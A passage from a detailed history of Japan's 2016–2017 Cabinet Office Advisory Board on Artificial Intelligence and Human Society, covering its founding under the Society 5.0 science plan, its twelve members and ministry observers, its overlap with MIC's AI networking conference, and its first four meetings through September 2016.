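# Japan's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, 2016–2017: founding, members and meetings

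## Why the government convened the board in May 2016

Japan's Cabinet Office convened the twelve-member Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society (*Jinkō chinō to ningen shakai ni kansuru kondankai*) in May 2016 to discuss what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for society. The members worked in engineering, law, economics, education, business and science-and-technology studies. Yuko Harayama, a full-time member of the government's science council, led the board, which met six times. Its report, *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書* (2017) (“Report of the Advisory Board on AI and Human Society”), is dated 24 March 2017.

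The board grew out of a passage on ethics in the sixth chapter of a five-year science plan. It first met just four months after the plan.

### The Cabinet Office, CSTI and Society 5.0

The Cabinet Office is a ministry-level body that serves the prime minister and coordinates policy across the ministries. It houses several councils on subjects that no single ministry is responsible for, including economic and fiscal policy, disaster management and gender equality (Harayama, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Society*). The prime minister chairs the one for science, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI). Its members include six other ministers: the chief cabinet secretary, the minister of state for science and technology policy, and the ministers responsible for communications, finance, education and science, and industry. Harayama calls the remaining eight members executive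 members. Kazuo Kyuma, who was one of them, lists them in *我が国の科学技術イノベーション戦略* (“Japan's Strategy for Science, Technology and Innovation”) as the president of the Science Council of Japan and seven experts. The prime minister appoints the experts for three years, with the consent of both houses of parliament.

Since January 2001, CSTI has had a legal basis in the act that established the Cabinet Office. It advises on basic science policy and on the allocation of research money and staff, evaluates large national projects, and can send the prime minister an opinion without being asked.

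Japan's main planning document for science is the Science and Technology Basic Plan, a five-year plan that looks ten years ahead. The cabinet adopted the fifth plan, for 2016–2020, on 22 January 2016. It set a target for public research spending of 1 percent of GDP, or 26 trillion yen over the five years, and introduced the slogan Society 5.0, meaning the stage of history after hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. The Cabinet Office's *懇談会設置の背景* (“Background to the Establishment of the Board”) defines Society 5.0 as a human-centred society that closely joins cyberspace and physical space. It is supposed to supply goods and services that fit people's varied needs, including needs they have not voiced, whatever their region, age, sex or language, and so to reconcile economic growth with solving social problems. This definition could cover almost any technology, but officials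 narrowed it on the next slide, whose heading calls AI the key to Society 5.0.

Economic growth mattered at least as much as human-centredness. Harayama (2016), in *GDP600兆円へ 科学技術イノベーション政策が目指すはSociety 5.0!* (roughly, “Towards a 600-trillion-yen GDP: Science Policy Aims for Society 5.0!”), presented Society 5.0 as one means of achieving a much larger economy, followed by charts of labour productivity, the working-age population and investment in information technology. A country short of workers has an obvious interest in machines that can take over some of the work, and a similar interest in people accepting them.

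### From the Basic Plan to the first meeting

In the plan's chapter on science and society, the cabinet named genetic diagnosis, regenerative medicine and AI among the technologies that increasingly raise ethical and legal questions for society as a whole to decide. It said that the state and others should provide formal or informal settings where different stakeholders can talk. Researchers from the humanities and social sciences should study the questions alongside natural scientists, and their results should help to forecast social benefits, social costs and unintended uses. On that basis, the government should consider new institutional frameworks and take the necessary steps. The cabinet also thought it desirable for the state and academic societies to write ethical guidelines where research made them necessary.

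Such work is usually called ELSI, short for the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology, a term from human genome research. Biomedicine was still the nearest model in 2016. Harayama listed two examples of ELSI in practice for the British-Japanese meeting: the Bioethics Committee, with its April 2016 interim report on genome editing, and the AI board, which started a month later.

The plan did not specify who should do this for AI. The cabinet settled the question on 24 May 2016 in the Comprehensive Strategy on Science, Technology and Innovation 2016, the yearly document that sets priorities under the plan. Its mostly enthusiastic preface said that wider use of AI would raise productivity, change industries, employment and ways of working, and give Japan a chance to build on its strength in manufacturing. It also acknowledged that people might use AI in unintended ways, which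 could affect the economy and society. The cabinet assigned CSTI to coordinate AI research across the country and to examine what needed to be done from the viewpoint of ELSI.

A second passage in the strategy calls for comprehensive research on ethical problems and social effects, with industry and academia taking part, and for enough money and staff to do it. It appears in the chapter on creating new industries, under a heading about regulatory reform and fostering social acceptance. That placement gives some reason for suspicion, because an ethics panel could easily become a way to make the public comfortable with a policy ministers had already chosen. But according to the minutes of the second meeting, held on 5 July (Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第二回）*, 2016), Harayama told members that the purpose was to discuss the problems behind people's anxiety, not to dispel it. She did hope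 the work would eventually clear up misconceptions about AI.

The Cabinet Office announced the first meeting on the day the cabinet adopted the strategy. The press release, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第１回）の開催について* (2016) (“On the Holding of the First Meeting”), invited the public to observe a two-hour session on 30 May and set a registration deadline of six o'clock on the evening after the announcement. The agenda already included presentations by the members. Assembling such a panel would have taken more than a day, so officials must have been preparing it while the strategy was still a draft. The January plan, rather than the May strategy, probably prompted the preparations.

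### Legal standing

The strategy gave the ELSI task to CSTI, but the Cabinet Office formally convened the board under its minister of state for science and technology policy, not as a CSTI body. The Cabinet Office's background slides and its notice of 7 July, *意見募集について* (2016) (“On the Call for Opinions”), both describe this arrangement. Harayama's English slides nevertheless list the board with CSTI's committees. The shorthand is understandable because she was a CSTI executive member and the Cabinet Office's bureau for science, technology and innovation served as secretariat to both bodies.

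Aiko Shimajiri was the minister in May 2016. Yosuke Tsuruho had taken over by the fourth meeting, on 6 September, which he attended as minister (Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）*, 2016). He also attended the last meeting, on 20 January 2017 (Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回） 議事録*, 2017).

The board's legal form was a *kondankai*, the last word of its Japanese name. A *kondankai* is a discussion meeting that a minister convenes to hear opinions. Unlike a statutory council, it makes no binding decisions. Such meetings are common in Japanese government. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, ran its own AI panel in much the same way. MIC's draft terms of reference for the panel's second phase, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）* (2016), describe it simply as a meeting of the director of the ministry's research institute.

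Members knew that the board's authority was limited. On 5 July Fumio Shimpo, a professor of information law at Keio University, warned against anything like the government's robot strategy, whose timetable assigned particular problems to particular ministries. Shimpo thought the Cabinet Office could gather opinions but should not hand down results for ministries to carry out. Harayama replied that she did not intend to give orders from above. The board would set out basic ideas, and the ministries would keep them in mind in their own work. She added later in the meeting that the board was not the place to demand changes to the law, though it could point out where existing law reached its limits. Any influence would have to come through the board's published report and the observers that eight ministries and government offices sent.

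### The mandate and its six guidelines

The mandate takes up one sentence. The board was to examine how AI and human society relate to each other, so that research on AI and the use of it would develop soundly. Six guidelines follow in the Cabinet Office's slides:

- include digitalization connected with AI;
- deal with technology that exists or will exist in the near future;
- take account of developments at home and abroad, and of the opinions of many of the people concerned;
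- work from concrete cases of the use of AI;
- pay attention to the balance between AI's benefits and its risks;
- aim for a society that is sustainable as a whole, however varied the pictures of the near future may be.

Harayama glossed the second one for her British-Japanese audience with the words “not science fiction!”

Some of these guidelines were probably added after the founding. On 5 July the secretariat was still presenting the restriction to near-term technology and the inclusion of digitalization as opinions raised in and around the first meeting. That day Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked for a statement that the goal was a sustainable human society. The notice of 7 July repeats the board's purpose without listing the six guidelines. The full list appears in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会* (2016), slides that officials prepared for MIC's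 panel in November. So it seems that the minister set the board's purpose and the board itself supplied a good part of the guidelines.

### What other bodies were already doing

MIC was already studying AI when the government convened the board in May 2016. On 2 February, it had opened a conference on “AI networking”, the linking of AI systems through networks, chaired by Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo. The conference published an interim report in April and a fuller one in June. It proposed a human-centred “wisdom network society”, made a first assessment of the effects and risks of AI networking, and drafted eight principles for AI development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

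The ministry took the eight principles abroad at once. On 29 and 30 April, a month before the Cabinet Office's board first met, the G7 countries' ministers for information and communications met in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC, handed out the draft principles and proposed that international discussion continue at the OECD and elsewhere. MIC recorded that the other countries agreed. Satoshi Narihara, a researcher at the ministry's institute, also presented the principles at an invitation-only meeting in the United States on 24 May, just before the first of several White House workshops on AI. He told the board in July that they had been received broadly favourably.

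MIC's principles address the people who build AI systems, but MIC was also studying some of the wider social questions before the Cabinet Office's board was convened. It had subgroups on the economy and on society and human beings. *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 第１回 経済分科会／社会・人間分科会 合同会合 議事概要* (2016), the summary of their joint session on 13 May, includes a talk on AI and labour law by Shinya Ouchi of Kobe University. Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist at Waseda University, was a member there. Both joined the Cabinet Office's board two weeks later, as did Matsuo, whom *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議（ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議） 第１回 議事概要* (2016) lists as attending MIC's opening session.

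Other parts of the government were also working on AI. According to the biography in Matsuo (2016), *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (“Will AI Surpass Humans?”), Matsuo sat on an industrial-structure panel at the economy ministry and a health and labour ministry group about work in 2035, as well as on bodies at MIC and the Cabinet Office. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public funding agency, had a “vision” for bringing next-generation AI into use, which the board heard about on 30 May. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters had begun discussing who should hold rights in works that AI creates. The education and science ministry was preparing a new AI centre at the research institute RIKEN.

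The Japan Science and Technology Agency was accepting proposals for a research programme of about six years on people and information technology. The programme's head, Jiro Kokuryo, told the board in July that it would mainly look at problems that had not yet surfaced and at technology still some way from use. The board was to start from the near term, so the work of the two was fairly clearly divided. Coordinating AI research also fell to a separate body. Kyuma's slides from 2017 show an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council leading the joint work of MIC and the education and economy ministries.

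On 5 July, Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, asked why the Cabinet Office should discuss these matters when so many other groups already were. Yanagawa's own answer was that the ministries were taking part and the members came from fields that rarely debate one another, so they could work out where ministries and disciplines would need to cooperate. Wakatabe thought some subjects would come up nowhere else, such as macroeconomic policy, the design of taxes and social security, and how a government should make policy while technology keeps changing. Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, was more worried that a panel made up only of specialists, in self-driving cars or personal data for example, would end up advising against everything.

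The point about disciplines is the weaker part of Yanagawa's case, because MIC's conference already included lawyers, economists and engineers. The ministries involved are a better reason for convening the board. The list of observers MIC drew up that autumn for the panel's second phase included the education and economy ministries but not those for health and labour, agriculture, or transport. Those three ministries, which together were responsible for hospitals, employment, farms and roads, all had observers at the Cabinet Office's board.

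## The chair, the members and the ministries at the table

Nine of the twelve members worked at universities or national research institutes. The other three were a lawyer in private practice, the head of a young AI company, and Harayama. The posts in the table come from the Cabinet Office's background slides. The last column counts attendance at the second, fourth, fifth and sixth meetings.

| Member | Post in 2016 | Field | Present (of 4) |
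|---|---|---|---|
| Yuko Harayama (chair) | Executive member, CSTI | Economics, innovation policy | 4 |
| Noriko Arai | Professor and centre director, National Institute of Informatics | Mathematics, AI and education | 4 |
| Arisa Ema | Project lecturer, University of Tokyo (general education) | Science and technology studies | 4 |
| Shinya Ouchi | Professor, Graduate School of Law, Kobe University | Labour law | 2 |
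| Fumio Shimpo | Professor, Faculty of Policy Management, Keio University | Information law, robot law | 3 |
| Shoko Suzuki | Professor, Graduate School of Education, Kyoto University | Philosophy of education | 3 |
| Toru Nishikawa | President and chief executive, Preferred Networks | Deep learning, business | 0 |
| Kazuo Hashimoto | Professor, research strategy centre, Waseda University | Information systems | 4 |
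| Izumi Hayashi | Lawyer, Sakurazaka law office | Intellectual property law | 4 |
| Yutaka Matsuo | Project associate professor, Graduate School of Engineering, University of Tokyo | AI, web mining | 4 |
| Noriyuki Yanagawa | Professor, Graduate School of Economics, University of Tokyo | Economics | 3 |
| Masazumi Wakatabe | Professor, Faculty of Political Science and Economics, Waseda University | Economics, macroeconomic policy | 3 |

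### Why Harayama took the chair

Harayama earned doctorates in education and in economics at the University of Geneva and taught there. In 2002 she became a professor at Tohoku University's engineering school, where she worked on the management of science and technology. She was deputy director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and industry from 2010 to 2012, and joined CSTI in 2013.

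Harayama was most likely chosen because she came from CSTI. The cabinet had given CSTI the ELSI task, but the board belonged to the minister, and a chair from CSTI kept the two together. She also knew the thinking behind the passage that led to the board. At the fourth meeting she recalled the discussions on science and society during the drafting of the Basic Plan. She said the drafters' central idea was that innovation needed good steering, not a brake, though people tended to see such discussions as slowing it down.

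This made her a committed chair, but hardly neutral. CSTI was supposed to promote AI research as well as examine its consequences, and a chair from outside the council might have been readier to ask whether some uses should go ahead. Harayama did tell the same meeting, though, that people might have a right not to use AI even where it offered new knowledge.

Her post was full-time, and in October and November 2016 she spoke at five international events, including a gathering of representatives from 35 countries and an OECD forum on the economic and social implications of AI.

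### What the members had done before

Arai, a mathematician who had first studied law, had led the Todai Robot project since 2011. Her team at the National Institute of Informatics was building software to take university entrance examinations, with the University of Tokyo's as the eventual target. By 2015 the software scored above the average candidate on a mock version of the national test, although it did not understand what it read. Arai therefore knew in some detail where the technology failed, and she applied that knowledge to schooling and to accidents involving self-driving cars. At the second meeting, an education ministry official cited the Todai Robot project as one of the ministry's earlier efforts in AI.

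Matsuo was the board's main expert on current AI research. He had worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and had been a visiting scholar at Stanford. According to *Matsuo Yutaka*, his 2015 Nippon.com profile, he was also chairing the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Ema joined that committee in 2015, according to her CV.

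The committee was writing an ethical code for AI researchers while the board was meeting. Matsuo shared a draft with the other members and told the sixth meeting, in January 2017, that a revised version would appear soon. The society published its ethical guidelines in February, a month before the date on the board's report. The Basic Plan had called for academic societies to write such guidelines, and two of the board's members were already doing so, so the board had less need to write rules for researchers itself.

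Nishikawa was the only member from a company. He had co-founded Preferred Networks in 2014 to apply deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to machines such as cars and industrial robots. In a short paper for the second meeting, he wrote that deep learning was already producing results in intuitive judgements such as recognising images, and that controlling a whole system, down to the individual devices, was becoming possible. He also expected software engineers to spend less time writing programs and checking every path through the code, and more time deciding how a model should learn and how to verify what it had learned.

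Hashimoto said he spoke as someone who builds systems. At the fifth meeting, he reminded the other members that designers of large conventional systems had long asked who a system was for and how it would change the place where people used it. The reminder was useful because the board could easily have treated every problem of computing as a problem of AI.

The three lawyers had different specialties. Ouchi worked on employment, and MIC made him a member of its subgroups after his guest talk there in May. Shimpo dealt with personal data and the newer field of robot law. At the sixth meeting he pointed out that the draft report seemed to credit the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence with a robot-law study group that belonged to the Information Network Law Association. Hayashi, who practised intellectual property law, knew how courts and insurers handled liability. She also told the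 secretariat about a mock trial that the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers held in early September.

The two economists were Yanagawa, who worked on contracts and finance, and Wakatabe, who worked on the history of economic thought and macroeconomic policy. Wakatabe had published *Japan's Great Stagnation and Abenomics* in 2015. His interest in monetary and fiscal policy was unusual for a panel on technology. Harayama admitted at the second meeting that the government's earlier discussions of AI had paid very little attention to macroeconomic policy.

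### Who spoke for ethics

The preface to the board's report lists philosophy among the members' fields, but nobody on the roster held a post in philosophy or ethics. The preface is almost certainly referring to Suzuki, whose field was the philosophy of education and whose post was in a school of education. She later co-wrote an article on AI for social good in *Philosophy & Technology*.

Suzuki's contributions were closer to philosophical anthropology than to an ethics of rules for conduct. At the fourth meeting she compared AI to the railway, which had changed how people experienced time and distance. She expected AI to change people's sense of their own bodies, abilities and feelings. The secretariat turned this into the draft's paragraph on changing views of what a human being is.

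Ema's field was science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. She had written her doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo on security, privacy and public attitudes towards surveillance technology, and had spent time at Sussex and Cornell. For her, ethics included deciding what people should keep when technology changes, such as the option of dealing with a human being. The secretariat credited that point to her in the draft it presented in October.

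The board had members who could discuss ethics but no specialist in moral philosophy, and this probably mattered. When Harayama opened the discussion of ethics at the fourth meeting, Arai began with legal responsibility for medical diagnoses, Hashimoto followed with credit checks, and Hayashi asked whether the board was supposed to discuss ethics first. Harayama said it was, and that ethics was the hardest subject to tackle. Suzuki and Ema brought the discussion back to ethics, but neither offered a method for deciding between competing moral claims.

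MIC had more people with relevant backgrounds, including three subgroup members who attended the joint session of 13 May: Minao Kukita, a philosopher who worked on robot ethics; Takehiro Ohya, a philosopher of law; and Shinichiro Inaba, a sociologist who wrote on social philosophy. None of the three joined the Cabinet Office's board.

### Who had no seat

The board had no member from a trade union, consumer group or patients' organisation, although its subjects included employment, personal services and medical diagnosis. Ouchi knew labour law but did not represent workers. Nobody on the roster was a doctor. Apart from the health ministry's official, the person closest to medicine was another observer, Atsushi Shinjo, a Keio professor and deputy government chief information officer who said he also worked in a medical faculty.

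The omission of labour looks odd given what the minister, Tsuruho, told the last meeting. He had just returned from Germany, where he said representatives of labour and management were discussing working life in the digital economy with academics and officials, and he said Japan was heading in exactly the same direction. His own board had no labour representative, and no management representative unless Nishikawa counts as one.

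Harayama (2023), in *Co-creation of Innovation with Researchers in Humanities and Social Sciences*, drew on the board's experience to recommend starting with a dialogue among many stakeholders. The board's membership supports her case for mixing disciplines much better than her case for involving many stakeholders. The board also sought outside opinions, through a public questionnaire in July that drew 110 responses and later through workshops. But members objected when an official summarised their views, which questionnaire respondents could not do.

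MIC's conference was larger and had more members from business. The ministry's undated list for its second phase, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧* (“Members of the Conference toward AI Network Society and Its Subcommittees”), has 34 full members, including the chair and vice-chair. Six were presidents or chairmen of large companies: NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Microsoft Japan and IBM Japan. Google and the Sumitomo Mitsui bank also had seats.

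Users also had a small place in MIC's group. Noriko Kondo, who ran a group on technology for older people, was a full member, and Keisuke Katsuki of an internet users' association sat on both subcommittees. Like the Cabinet Office's board, it had no members from unions or patients' groups. Consumers eventually got a seat in a Cabinet Office group on AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), a summary of a joint meeting on AI strategy and regulation, lists an official of the national association of consumer advisers among the members of a new study group.

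The board's small size helped discussion, because twelve people can answer one another in two hours, which is mostly impossible for 34. Another advantage was that, with few company heads on the board, firms selling AI products had little direct influence on the discussion.

### The overlap with MIC

Half of the board's members also worked with MIC in 2016 or shortly afterwards. Wakatabe belonged to a subgroup of the ministry's first conference. Shimpo, Suzuki and Matsuo are listed as full members for the second phase, and Suzuki is also listed as an organising member. Shimpo and Matsuo also sat on the subcommittee that worked on principles for AI development, and Ouchi sat on the subcommittee that assessed AI's effects. Ema sat on both subcommittees.

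MIC also sent an observer to the board, and the Cabinet Office bureau that served as the board's secretariat had an observer at MIC's conference.

When several of the same people raised a concern in both bodies, the agreement is poor evidence that the bodies reached it independently or that it was widely shared. But the overlap also gave the board, which had no powers, a way to influence the ministries. When Wakatabe asked at the last meeting for agreed policy proposals, Harayama answered that specific proposals to ministries would be difficult at that stage. She added that several members were already taking part in the work of MIC and other ministries.

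### Observers and secretariat

The eight observers came from the Cabinet Secretariat's IT strategy office, the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, and the ministries responsible for communications (MIC), education and science, health and labour, agriculture, industry, and transport. Most of the officials ranked at about division director. They could take ideas back to their ministries but were too junior to promise much.

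Some of the observers joined the discussion. At the fourth meeting, Shinjo, who attended for the IT strategy office, urged the board to spend more time on the improvements AI could bring. In October he objected to a line about how far to "supervise" the use of AI by old people as well as children. He thought it could give the wrong impression now that people stayed healthy past eighty. Harayama accepted his comments.

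All eight bodies sent someone to the second meeting. The agriculture ministry had nobody at the fourth, and the industry ministry had nobody at the fifth or sixth, when members were discussing the structure and text of the report. The industry ministry's absence is more surprising, given how much the government hoped AI would do for Japanese industry.

Yoshio Yamawaki took over as the secretariat's director-general shortly before the second meeting. Two people below him did most of the presenting. Hideo Fuseda, a director in the bureau, introduced the papers and summarised what members had said or written. Michiteru Kitazaki, a psychologist from Toyohashi University of Technology, was a senior policy fellow. By the fourth meeting he was explaining the issue table to the members, and in January he took them through the draft report chapter by chapter. He also spoke alongside Harayama at the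 British-Japanese meeting in November.

The secretariat had considerable influence because members mostly worked from its summaries. It grouped their comments, chose which ones to highlight and condensed them into common issues. Members usually praised the summaries, but Ema remarked in October that her comment about military research had been made much softer.

### Attendance

Attendance at the four meetings in the table averaged about 79 percent, or 38 of 48 possible places. Eleven of the twelve members took part in the second meeting, on 5 July, with Ouchi joining remotely from Kobe. Eight came on 6 September, nine on 18 October and ten on 20 January. Harayama, Arai, Ema, Hashimoto, Hayashi and Matsuo attended all four. Wakatabe told the others in July that he had also missed the opening meeting in May.

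Attendance was respectable for busy people, but absences left some discussions short of relevant experts. The two economists, Yanagawa and Wakatabe, and the labour lawyer, Ouchi, all missed the September meeting, where the secretariat first presented its draft of the common issues. The draft had a page on economic questions, including the effects on workers. In October, Ouchi and Shimpo were both away, so Hayashi was the only lawyer present when Arai criticised the legal section for concentrating on near-term matters such as insurance and copyright.

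Nishikawa missed all four, although his company, Preferred Networks, gave a presentation on transport and manufacturing at the third meeting, which the board held in private on 28 July. At the last meeting, Arai attributed the report's use of "AI technology" instead of "AI" to a comment from Maruyama, a colleague of Nishikawa's. But nobody from an AI company was present when members argued over the report's wording in October and January.

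## May to September 2016: settling the scope and the method

### 30 May: existing and near-term technology

The first meeting consisted mostly of briefings. The agenda in the meeting notice began with a survey of AI debates in Japan and abroad, then covered MIC's conference on AI networking, NEDO's vision for next-generation AI and short talks by the members. Only the final item, after these, concerned how the board should proceed.

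Officials circulated draft minutes of this meeting at the next one. By September, Hideo Fuseda of the secretariat was tracing two of the board's guidelines to the earlier meeting: to consider only existing and near-term technology, and to include digitalization.

The board did not define how near "near-term" was. On 5 July Shinya Ouchi, the labour lawyer, pointed out that effects on employment arrive gradually, and that the next five or six years are more or less foreseeable but the next twenty hardly are. Noriko Arai was willing to look about thirty years ahead, provided that the technology already existed in an early form, as blockchain did. Shoko Suzuki preferred to measure time by people's lives, starting with the ten-year-olds who would be adults by about 2025. Yuko Harayama, in the chair, never set a number of years. She wanted to begin with what was already happening or reasonably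 foreseeable and keep the later effects in view. This approach was workable but loose, and in September Yutaka Matsuo was still wondering what level of technology the secretariat's examples assumed.

### 5 July: the dispute over concrete cases

The second meeting opened with Jiro Kokuryo's talk on the Japan Science and Technology Agency's new research programme. The members then turned to a long digest of their own opinions, which officials had compiled from the first meeting, a questionnaire, interviews and MIC's conference. They soon disagreed about whether to work from particular cases.

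Fumio Shimpo, the information lawyer, accepted that talk about the distant future would be abstract. But he feared that if members worked through one narrow problem after another, they would overlook the broader issues and might propose regulation that nobody would later need. He also feared that the attention alone could discourage researchers. He thought a rush to settle what was right and wrong would make this worse, and he wanted the cases to serve only as material for brainstorming.

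Arai thought vagueness would do the same damage. If the board offered only generalities, the ministries' own committees would take them up, each considering only its own area, and become timid. A list of worries alone would leave the ministries unsure what to do. The Cabinet Office could be both broad and concrete, and could ask how people might gain the most from a technology at the least risk.

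Harayama tried to settle the matter by proposing that the board start from near-term cases and draw wider implications from them. Shimpo agreed, on the condition that the board left the ministries to develop their own policies in parallel, with many stakeholders involved. Harayama accepted this.

Arai then said that she and Shimpo seemed to mean different things by "concrete". Her model was the MIT Media Lab, where AI engineers, roboticists and ethicists argued over what should follow if a self-driving car got into a particular kind of accident. She said that some of these cases shook the foundations of modern law, and that publishing such a discussion would show citizens and companies that the government was thinking about the problem. If the government kept silent, she said, companies might be too frightened to develop anything.

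I think it is fair to say that Arai had found the misunderstanding.

 Shimpo objected to concrete instructions and Arai was asking for concrete examples, and a board can easily produce the second without the first.

Noriyuki Yanagawa and Masazumi Wakatabe, the two economists, agreed with Arai on the need for cases and also asked what only a Cabinet Office body could do. Yanagawa questioned the draft guideline's reference to a society in which near-term technology had "spread". Engineers might see the technology coming, he said, but whether it would spread was uncertain, and most of the problems lay there. Wakatabe wanted the board to consider the content of policy and also who in government should discuss a new technology and how they should reach decisions. If that were clear, people outside government would know where to look.

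Later in the meeting Shimpo brought up the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. He said it was very easy to understand but about the hardest to solve. In his view, the question of who could make the rule for self-driving cars had to come before the question of what the cars should do. The state could impose a uniform rule, carmakers could regulate themselves, or users could choose.

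The board settled on Harayama's answer. It could not supply solutions, but it could point out the problems, set out the options within existing arrangements and show where those arrangements fell short. The ministries would remain free to act as they saw fit. Arai got the cases she wanted, and Shimpo got most of the safeguards he wanted. The drawback was that the board would seldom have to say which option it preferred.

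### Choosing the cases

Fuseda proposed picking about three cases that ordinary people could understand and that raised many kinds of question at once. Officials had drafted a list of five areas: mobility, manufacturing, finance, personal services and communication. They chose areas of human activity because a list of technologies would have made the issues harder to picture.

Members immediately wanted changes. Shimpo noticed that medicine was missing, although it involves some of the most sensitive personal information. Arai wanted education and training treated separately, since every industry would need them. She also raised a problem that nobody had listed, which was that sufficiently good profiling could destroy the basis of insurance, because insurance works only when people cannot know who will fall ill or have an accident. Izumi Hayashi, the intellectual property lawyer, would have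 been content with a single case. Yanagawa preferred to keep the choice open, because nobody yet knew what general lessons the cases were supposed to illustrate.

The members agreed to begin with mobility. Arisa Ema immediately asked them not to start from the self-driving car. She said the board should first ask why and how people want to travel, since some would rather drive themselves and others might prefer to share a ride for company.

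Finance was later merged into personal services, leaving four areas. In September Fuseda said that the board had made this change, and he listed it among the results of the second meeting. But the minutes of 5 July record no such decision, and the call for opinions of 7 July still listed finance separately, with medicine now added to personal services. Officials probably merged the two areas while preparing for the third meeting. They gave no reason, and the closest thing to one is Hayashi's remark that finance, personal services and communication all raised the question of how to use personal data.

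That reasoning works for credit checks, which became the main financial example, but it works badly for some of the other questions in the July call, such as who bears the losses when automated trading inflates a bubble, or whether blockchain payments could weaken a central bank's control over money. Those questions stayed in the secretariat's collection of members' opinions, *懇談会での議論の抜粋* ("Excerpts from the Board's Discussions"), but no longer fit naturally among the cases.

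### The July consultation and the White House

From 7 to 31 July, the Cabinet Office invited comments through its website. Respondents could write about any of the board's six viewpoints (ethics, law, economy, society, education, and research and development) or about something else, and could refer to one of the five areas. Officials supplied sample questions for each area, some of them far from technical, such as how far businesses should be allowed to go in selling romance with AI.

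The office received 110 relevant submissions. Company employees, researchers and engineers made up more than half of the respondents. Nearly all respondents were in their thirties, forties or fifties, and 83 percent were men. Hardly any were very old, although the very old were mentioned most often in the discussion as needing help from AI. Fuseda told the board that the respondents were volunteers and did not represent the population.

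Many comments in *公開意見募集* (“Public Call for Opinions”), the Cabinet Office's summary of the results, were practical, though one person expected AI to exterminate humanity to clean up the planet. One respondent wanted robots to help with night-time medication and wandering in dementia, saying that home care soon collapses once the family cannot sleep. Another thought fully self-driving cars essential for old and disabled people in depopulated areas. Others proposed an accident investigation body with powers fixed in advance, limits on extremely fast share trading, and a legal status for AI modelled on the rules for people with limited legal capacity. Some respondents saw AI as the remedy for Japan's labour shortage, while others feared for their jobs or their children's.

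The sample questions may have shaped some of the answers. One comment on security in the summary matches, word for word, an example that officials had printed in the call. So the consultation is better evidence of the issues that interested people could think of than of what worried the public. At least one member, Hayashi, used it that way. In September she cited the responses when she asked the board to consider security against malicious use and how AI could simplify public services such as applications for long-term care.

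The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had opened a request for information on 27 June, with ten topics and a limit of 2,000 characters per comment. Fuseda described it to the board on 5 July and said that the Japanese consultation, then in preparation, was not a reaction to it. He expected the Japanese consultation to have a limit of about 800 characters. Japanese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so the two limits differed less in practice.

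The larger difference was in the meetings. The American office held four workshops on AI that summer, each with its own speakers. At the first, on 24 May, researchers in law and engineering met business people, officials and members of the public. Satoshi Narihara of MIC, who attended, heard many of the concerns the Japanese board had raised, including jobs, liability for accidents and a public image of AI taken from Hollywood. Participants in the second workshop also discussed criminal justice, particularly how to judge a system for predicting arrests that mostly picked out black and Hispanic people. At the fourth, one speaker warned that only large companies and states could afford the computing power for machine learning, so individuals would depend on models they could not control.

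The public could watch the board's open meetings but not join the discussion. The board held its own workshops later, in the autumn. The same twelve people kept returning to the same questions, though, which gave them a chance to revise their method.

### 28 July: the closed meeting

The first two meetings were open to the public, and the notice for the second also allowed journalists to report on it. At the end of that meeting Fuseda said the next might have to be closed. Members had talked about getting people's honest views, and some of the material could be sensitive.

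Arai had asked for companies to tell the board frankly what they could put into use and which gaps in the law stood in their way. She did not want the board to learn about technology from the government's own research programmes, where people tend to promise that everything will work. So on 28 July the board heard from two companies: Money Design, an online investment adviser, spoke about finance, and Preferred Networks spoke about mobility and manufacturing.

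The Cabinet Office's timeline lists the speakers and the agenda and marks the meeting as closed. Officials also circulated a draft summary in September, and Fuseda went through the main opinions without saying who had expressed them. One was that Japanese companies worried so much about their reputations that uncertainty alone could hold them back, and that some consensus on the common problems would help. Others had asked for more attention to benefits, and for separate messages to the state, companies and individuals. Ema later recalled hearing in the finance discussion that a certain share of people would always want a human being to deal with them. These accounts don't include what the companies said about their own plans or legal difficulties, so it is hard to tell whether closing the meeting produced the frankness Arai had hoped for.

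The meeting changed the method. In July Fuseda had hoped that comparing the cases would reveal universal issues. Members objected that no set of cases could cover everything, and the secretariat lowered its aim to finding "common" issues. The members also thought the manufacturing and personal services areas were overloaded, and rejected the idea that each area should have one desirable future.

### 6 September: the issue table

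By the fourth meeting, the secretariat had a procedure that Harayama later presented in English as a "case-based approach". Officials started with an area of activity, such as mobility, and imagined specific near-future uses of AI, including situations where something might go wrong. They sorted the resulting questions under the six viewpoints. This produced far too much text, so they chose a few uses from each area and cut the questions down.

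The last step was to draw up the issue table. Officials set the four areas (mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and dialogue and exchange) side by side, with a sheet for each viewpoint, and framed similar questions in the same colour. The clearest example is the law sheet, which listed a crash during automated driving, an accident with a powered suit that misreads its wearer's muscle signals, a mistaken diagnosis, and a loss caused by a bad machine translation. These became the single common issue of who is responsible when AI causes harm.

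Applied to self-driving cars, the table gave the following questions.

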